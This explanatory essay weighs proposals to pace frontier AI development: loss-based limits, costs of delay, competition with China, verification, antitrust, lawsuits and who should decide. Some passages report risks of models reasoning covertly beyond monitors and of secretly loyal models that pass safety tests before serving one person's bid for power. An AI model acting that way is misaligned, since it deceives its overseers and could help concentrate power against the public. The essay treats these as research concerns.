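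Loss has an advantage over computing power, the measure that California's law uses. Better methods let a developer build a stronger model with the same number of chips, and a limit on computing power would miss this. OpenAI found that as models get better at predicting text, they also get better at reasoning without writing their reasoning down, so a limit on loss would restrain one of the changes that make models harder to monitor.

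But pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns afterwards. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. A limit based on loss alone would have shown hardly any progress during the years when models learned to reason and work as agents. Companies also split text differently and test on different data, so their losses aren't directly comparable.

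Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped the field would agree on common limits. Ajeya Cotra of METR also considers loss a natural measure to track. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in reply, but thinks a complete system would have to make up for the measure's weaknesses.

Pachocki's proposal allows other measurements, so most of these problems look fixable. Defining the milestone for oversight will be harder. A company could promise, for example, not to go below a loss of 0.70 until its monitors and reviewers catch 95 percent of planted faults. No company has yet published a test of its human reviewers that would show how close it is to such a milestone.

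### What would a delay cost?

Slowing AI progress could delay cures and economic growth. Amodei takes this objection seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

Suppose AI would eventually save a million lives a year, and pacing delayed this by 126 days. The delay would cost

1,000,000 × 126/365 = about 345,000 lives

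If AI also added one percentage point to annual growth, the same delay would leave the world economy about 0.35 percent smaller than it would otherwise be. These losses are large, and poor and sick people would bear much of them.

In a world of 8 billion people, the delay would be worth the lives lost to it if it cut the risk of everyone dying by more than about 1 in 23,000. Many people who work on AI safety think a well-used delay could reduce the risk by far more. Someone who puts the total risk at one in a million would reject the delay. Supporters of pacing also have to show that a particular delay would reduce the risk at all, since just as many lives would be lost if the time were wasted.

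The estimate of 345,000 lives is probably too high, because pacing would not take existing models away from scientists and hospitals. New drugs also have to go through trials, where a faster frontier model can't make patients respond sooner. More lives would be lost if the delay held back models that could make medical discoveries, as a long halt probably would.

### Would China catch up?

If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the United States could lose its lead without making the world safer. American officials worry about this, and Amodei gives it as one of his reasons for opposing a full stop.

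His answer is to slow down by less than the lead and protect the lead in other ways, such as export controls on chips. According to Parekh, he estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A four-month delay would use up between a third and two thirds of that. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to hold China back and has room to take reasonable precautions. Both assume that the estimate of the lead is about right and that export controls work.

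Amodei also hopes China would accept some limits. He argues that a country gives up relatively little by moving from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" if its rival does the same. He compares this to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

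In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) doubts that slowing down only as much as the American lead allows could be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. If an extra year or two of research would be enough, the United States could gain much of that time without China. Nobody knows how long the research will take, which explains much of the disagreement between people who all want to slow down.

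### Could anyone check compliance?

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modeled on the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It accepted that the leading developers would need a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American. Inspectors can count missiles, but an improvement in training methods may be a few lines of code. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* warns that advances in algorithms and data are hard to measure and control.

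Some limits are easier to check than others, depending on what they cover. A large pretraining run needs tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so an inspector with access to a company's data centers would have a good chance of finding one. A waiting period is harder to check, because the inspector has to know which model the agents used and what they were working on. Embedded evaluators could look this up in the company's records. A hash would show whether a registered model had changed, but it would not help an inspector find a model the company never registered.

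A general limit on the rate of progress would be the hardest to check. A developer that discovered a better training method could keep it secret until the limit rose.

These checks also need access, which American companies have only begun to grant and Chinese companies have not offered to foreign inspectors. The objection is therefore much stronger against a global speed limit than against an American one. It is also a reason to develop the tools before anyone needs them, as the employees asked.

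### Would it be legal for rivals to agree?

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. If two carmakers agreed to delay a better engine, customers would lose out, and a court could punish both companies. An agreement between leading AI developers to delay better models would look much the same, even if their reason was safety. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

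Antitrust regulators have good reasons to be suspicious of companies that meet to discuss how fast to improve their models. Those companies could also discuss prices, or set a safety standard that a smaller rival can't afford to meet.

A company can usually decide on its own to slow down without breaking competition law. Under Pachocki's proposal, each developer would adopt the limits individually, which lowers the legal risk but doesn't remove it, because a court might treat a series of public promises as an agreement. Congress could remove most of the doubt by imposing the same limit on every frontier developer, or by exempting narrow safety agreements supervised by a government agency. The competition-law objection is therefore a reason to involve the government rather than to reject pacing.

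### Is pacing too weak?

Other critics think Amodei's plan does far too little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a simple estimate of what a 14-day wait would achieve. If six more generations of models separate us from a point of no return, six waits would add

6 × 14 = 84 days

This optimistically assumes that research stops completely during each wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) drops that assumption. It uses a model by the AI Futures Project to estimate how much the waits would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The estimated delay was 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. The effect was small because agents continued the research with the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse.

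Nobody can test this model against a past case, so we should have little confidence in the exact figures. But they point to a gap in Amodei's case, because he wants an extra year or two and his proposed waits would gain about four months at the lower end. If the effect kept growing at the same rate, gaining a year would take a wait of about six months. The AI Futures Project has discussed a much stricter rule, under which developers could use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

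Amodei could answer that the rule would create a mechanism that an agency can tighten later. This is reasonable if the agency has the staff and political support to do it. Anthropic has also called its 14-day wait an experiment that it may lengthen. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends shows how much pressure the company faces from investors and rivals.

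Häggström wants developers to stop. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Supporters of this position call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander has argued against it. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have replied in its defense.

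The case for one company stopping alone depends on how competitors and governments would respond. If competitors simply took its customers and staff, the world might lose a relatively careful developer and gain a few months at most. If the decision shocked governments into acting, it could achieve far more than any 14-day wait. News of Jacob Coxon's resignation reached about 100 million people, so a leading company's decision to stop would get attention, but nobody can say whether it would lead to a law.

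Lifland proposes something in between. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. China could exploit this plan by negotiating slowly while it caught up, so the United States would have to decide in advance how long to wait.

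Amodei considers a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also believes developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His concern about authoritarian states is a weaker objection to Lifland's plan, which allows for China refusing. A halt is also more feasible than pacing in one respect, because inspectors could enforce a ban on large training runs without judging which research counts as safety work.

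### What have the companies done since September?

Anthropic has backed its statements with some actions that required sacrifice. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Parekh reports that it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It also postponed its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of more than a third of the usual time between major models.

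But frontier development continued. Google published its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in October. In November, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2. Don't Worry About the Vase describes a huge improvement in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's appeal with METR's finding about his company.

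In the first eleven weeks, the calls to slow down had no visible effect on what reached customers. These releases don't prove that the companies were insincere. Much of the work on a model released in November has probably happened by September, and METR's study of Anthropic began before Amodei's essay. Pacing also allows companies to release new models.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models only on November 30, a few weeks after the release of Fable 5.2. By then it had also raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had told Scientific American in June that he didn't think Anthropic's earlier proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". On the day of the offering, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

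Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the company announced the delay. This is weak evidence because it covers only one morning's trading, and rumors about a breakthrough in codebreaking were circulating at the same time. Still, it doesn't support the idea that shareholders will punish any company that waits six weeks.

OpenAI's clearest contribution has been to publish its losses, even though this showed competitors where it stood. Anthropic published its own within two weeks. Neither company has yet named a loss it will not go below. Anthropic's next real test comes in January, when it has to decide whether its security and alignment work is good enough to start the postponed run.

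## Which people should have the final say?

Anthropic's executives will decide in January whether to start the postponed run. People outside the company whom the resulting model might harm will have no vote, and neither will patients who hope it will help find a cure. Calling for "human oversight" doesn't settle whether these groups should have a vote, because oversight by executives alone is also human oversight.

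Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that other people have to live with. Deciding wisely doesn't give an executive that right, and an elected government can have it even if it decides badly.

| Who decides | Knowledge | Accountability | Danger of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Know most about unreleased models, if staff pass on bad news | Answer mainly to owners and directors | Could put profit or their own power first |
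| Elected governments | Know less about the technology, but can demand information | Answer to voters and courts | Could punish critics, or use AI to stay in office |
| Courts | Depend on the parties' evidence, but can compel more | Have to give reasons, and higher courts can reverse them | Gain little power themselves, but one error could affect a whole industry |
| The public | Knows little about unreleased models, but knows which risks it would accept | Lives with the results | A majority could impose risks on a minority |

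Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and found limited trust in every institution it asked about. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20 percent for the federal government and 43 percent for independent experts. Yet 71 percent wanted the government involved, which is compatible with low trust in it because people can want a check on companies without trusting whoever provides it. Independent experts are not elected, and respondents may have had very different experts in mind.

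### Fewer people who can refuse

A leader who wants to do something seriously wrong usually needs help. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and engineers can resign or tell a journalist. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check on leaders. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. The head of an AI project could secretly train models to be loyal to him or her, and the models might pass every safety test before acting on that loyalty. A small group could also keep the best models to itself and use them for hacking, persuasion or weapons design.

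Automated research makes the last two easier. If agents do most of the work, fewer people know what went into a model, and faster progress could widen the leading project's advantage over everyone else. Suppose a plot needs the help of 1,000 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 99.996 percent

With 10 people, it falls to about 10 percent. The first figure is too high for real organizations, where people share loyalties and fears and so tend to refuse together or not at all. But the effect of needing fewer people is clear.

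Staff have used their power over a company's leadership before. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. The threat worked because OpenAI could not operate without them. They used it to support a leader, so employees don't always restrain the people in charge.

The evidence that developers need fewer people is only partial. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August agents in interactive use worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, and that junior roles made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Neither finding shows that the workforce is shrinking. But Wilmers and colleagues also found that even nontechnical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. People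 can't refuse to take part in something they haven't noticed, so their ability to refuse could weaken as a check even while headcount is growing.

The coup scenario also requires AI that is much more capable than today's and that people have put in charge of important institutions. Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the argument is a forecast. It is still a good reason not to leave one executive in sole control of the most capable models.

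### Would government control be safer?

A government that took over the leading developers would have their models as well as an army and a police force. A president who controls the police has less reason to fear arrest for breaking the law than a chief executive does. Strong government control could therefore make a seizure of power easier, even if voters had chosen that government.

The risk of giving officials the final say depends largely on whether they can only block models or also use them. An agency that can only block models may play favorites, but it can't use them to spy on opponents. In practice, though, an official could demand private access to a model in exchange for approving it. Congress could make this harder by giving one agency the power to approve models, barring it from using them except for tests, and having a court or a congressional committee review how other agencies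 use them.

To divide power, Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their most capable systems with several parties and have auditors look for secret loyalties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a single disloyal model could not control all of them.

Dividing authority has a cost. Suppose three independent bodies can each veto a model, and each catches half of the dangerous ones. Together they catch

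1 − 0.5³ = 88 percent

If three people can each veto a model, and each independently rejects 10 percent of safe models by mistake, together they reject 27 percent of them. Multiple vetoes are therefore better suited to rare, irreversible decisions, such as putting a model in charge of weapons, than to routine releases.

Published rules for a model's conduct are another safeguard. A developer could train its models to refuse to help anyone, including its own executives, seize power illegally, and publish that rule. The models would then provide some of the protection that soldiers provide when they refuse illegal orders. Outsiders could test whether the models follow the rule, and would notice if the company quietly deleted it.

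Anthropic already publishes a "constitution" for Claude, but Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, repeat a colleague's criticism that it has no enforcement mechanism. Developers also keep versions of their models that lack safeguards, for use in testing, and an executive with access to one could get around any published rule. The rules would have to cover internal models, and more than one person would have to control access to any exempt models. Even then, a secretly disloyal model might follow the rules only during tests.

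### Can a court stop frontier development?

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want one order barring the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of the filing, and another barring AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable systems.

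The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- building AI that matches or far exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
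- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers could lose control of

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which broadly means interfering with a whole community's health, safety or use of property.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If the warning is right, compulsory insurance can't fully replace oversight, because no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes.

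Private plaintiffs under this law must show they have lost money or property. The nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna on a similar basis in 2023, so the claim is at least plausible.

It will be harder to show that the companies' conduct is unlawful and that a freeze is the right remedy. Executives' warnings show that they take the danger seriously, but a dangerous activity isn't necessarily illegal. The judge would also need a way to tell whether a new system is "more capable", and experts haven't agreed on one. The order would bind only the defendants, so developers elsewhere could carry on. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had already reported lawyers' doubts about suing before a disaster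 happens. As of November 13, no judge had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

Other plaintiffs have asked for less. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request is pending. Eight states want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A judge who granted the states' request would have to decide which human values to apply.

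The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses the same state law against OpenAI and focuses on the attack on Hugging Face. Courts are more used to this kind of case, because the judge can examine what one company did and whether its precautions were adequate. Lawsuits can also force companies to produce internal records and executives to testify under oath, which would be useful even if no judge ever ordered a freeze.

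Courts can't easily set a coherent policy, though, because they rule on whatever cases people bring. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a September antitrust suit alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI down, potentially harming paying subscribers. One court could therefore punish companies for slowing down together while another considers ordering them to stop development.

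### Asking the public

Companies have consulted many people about AI. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. The interviews show what users care about, but they leave out people who avoid AI, and participants didn't have to weigh one another's arguments or agree on anything.

Two experiments in 2023 came closer to letting the public write rules. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The resulting rules overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. Anthropic trained a model on the public's rules and found it less biased than a comparison model on tests covering nine social categories, and about as good at language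 and math.

Participants in that experiment voted but did not discuss the proposals. Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab had 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read background material, talk in small groups and question experts. They answered the same questions before and after deliberating. Majorities accepted chatbots that act like humans or draw on past conversations, as long as users know.

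These experiments show that ordinary people can produce usable rules for a chatbot. Participants weren't asked whether to train a much more capable model, so the results don't show that a similar group could decide that. A citizens' assembly could consider part of that question, such as how much delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk. It would need evidence from inside the companies, and someone with power would have to commit to answering its recommendations. In both experiments, the company decided what to do with the results.

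### What could AI companies borrow from Meta?

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. Two of its members, Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, want AI companies to create similar bodies. Under their proposal, members would have fixed terms and funding that the company can't withdraw. The body would judge the company against standards that the company can't change for convenience, and publish its reasons. The company would have to obey some decisions and respond publicly to the rest.

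Appointees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust now hold a majority on the company's board. The trust's governing agreement isn't public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders have little-understood powers to override it.

The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions, which bind Meta to restore or remove particular posts. It has also made more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta has adopted about 75 percent of them in whole or in part. That is a respectable record for a body without legal powers, but the percentage doesn't reflect how important each recommendation was.

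Meta's Oversight Board has much less influence over the company's largest decisions. In January 2025, Meta rewrote its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its US fact-checking program. The board later criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and departing from its regular procedure. An AI company could obey a similar board in hundreds of small disputes and still decide on its own to train a dangerous model.

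The board also usually acts after a post has gone up or come down. A platform can then restore a post it wrongly removed, but an AI company can't retrieve stolen weights. A similar body for AI would be most useful for disputes about whether a company has followed its own rules. For example, Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's threshold for automated research. An independent panel could have seen the secret evidence and published a binding answer.

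### Should the people who know most decide?

Staff at AI companies expect a very different future from the one most Americans expect. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91 percent of responding Anthropic staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. Over half of those staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

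Anthropic surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August. According to a Korean summary of the surveys, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the two groups see current AI in much the same way. They disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, so public ignorance of what AI can already do doesn't fully explain the gap.

Staff may be right, because they see new models first. But their work suits AI unusually well, and they may expect the same gains everywhere. Among staff, 59 percent say that AI cuts the time for suitable tasks to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work. Staff also chose to join a company betting on rapid progress, and those who answered the survey may differ from those who did not.

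Even if the staff are right about the future, that doesn't mean they should decide what risks to take. A surgeon knows the odds of an operation better than the patient does, but the patient decides whether to have it. Everyone effectively shares the risks of frontier AI, so people can't each decide for themselves and need a collective way to choose. The survey doesn't show that they would choose to stop. When Anthropic asked Americans in late 2025 what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44 percent put prioritizing safety over growth among their top three answers, but only 27 percent included slowing development.

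The gap is a strong reason to give the public and its representatives better information. Sacher and colleagues found that among both the public and the staff, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that the link is about equally strong in the two groups. This suggests the public might draw many of the same conclusions as the staff if it saw the same evidence, at least about jobs. Legislators who learn about a new ability only when a company releases it will be making rules for models the company has already surpassed.

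Elected legislators have the best claim to decide how much risk a company may impose on other people. Agencies and outside experts are better placed to judge whether a particular model stays within that limit, and courts can check that officials follow the law. Executives would still run the research and should always be free to stop it without permission. If major models keep appearing about every 110 days, roughly 13 will arrive during a four-year presidential term, too many for voters to review themselves.
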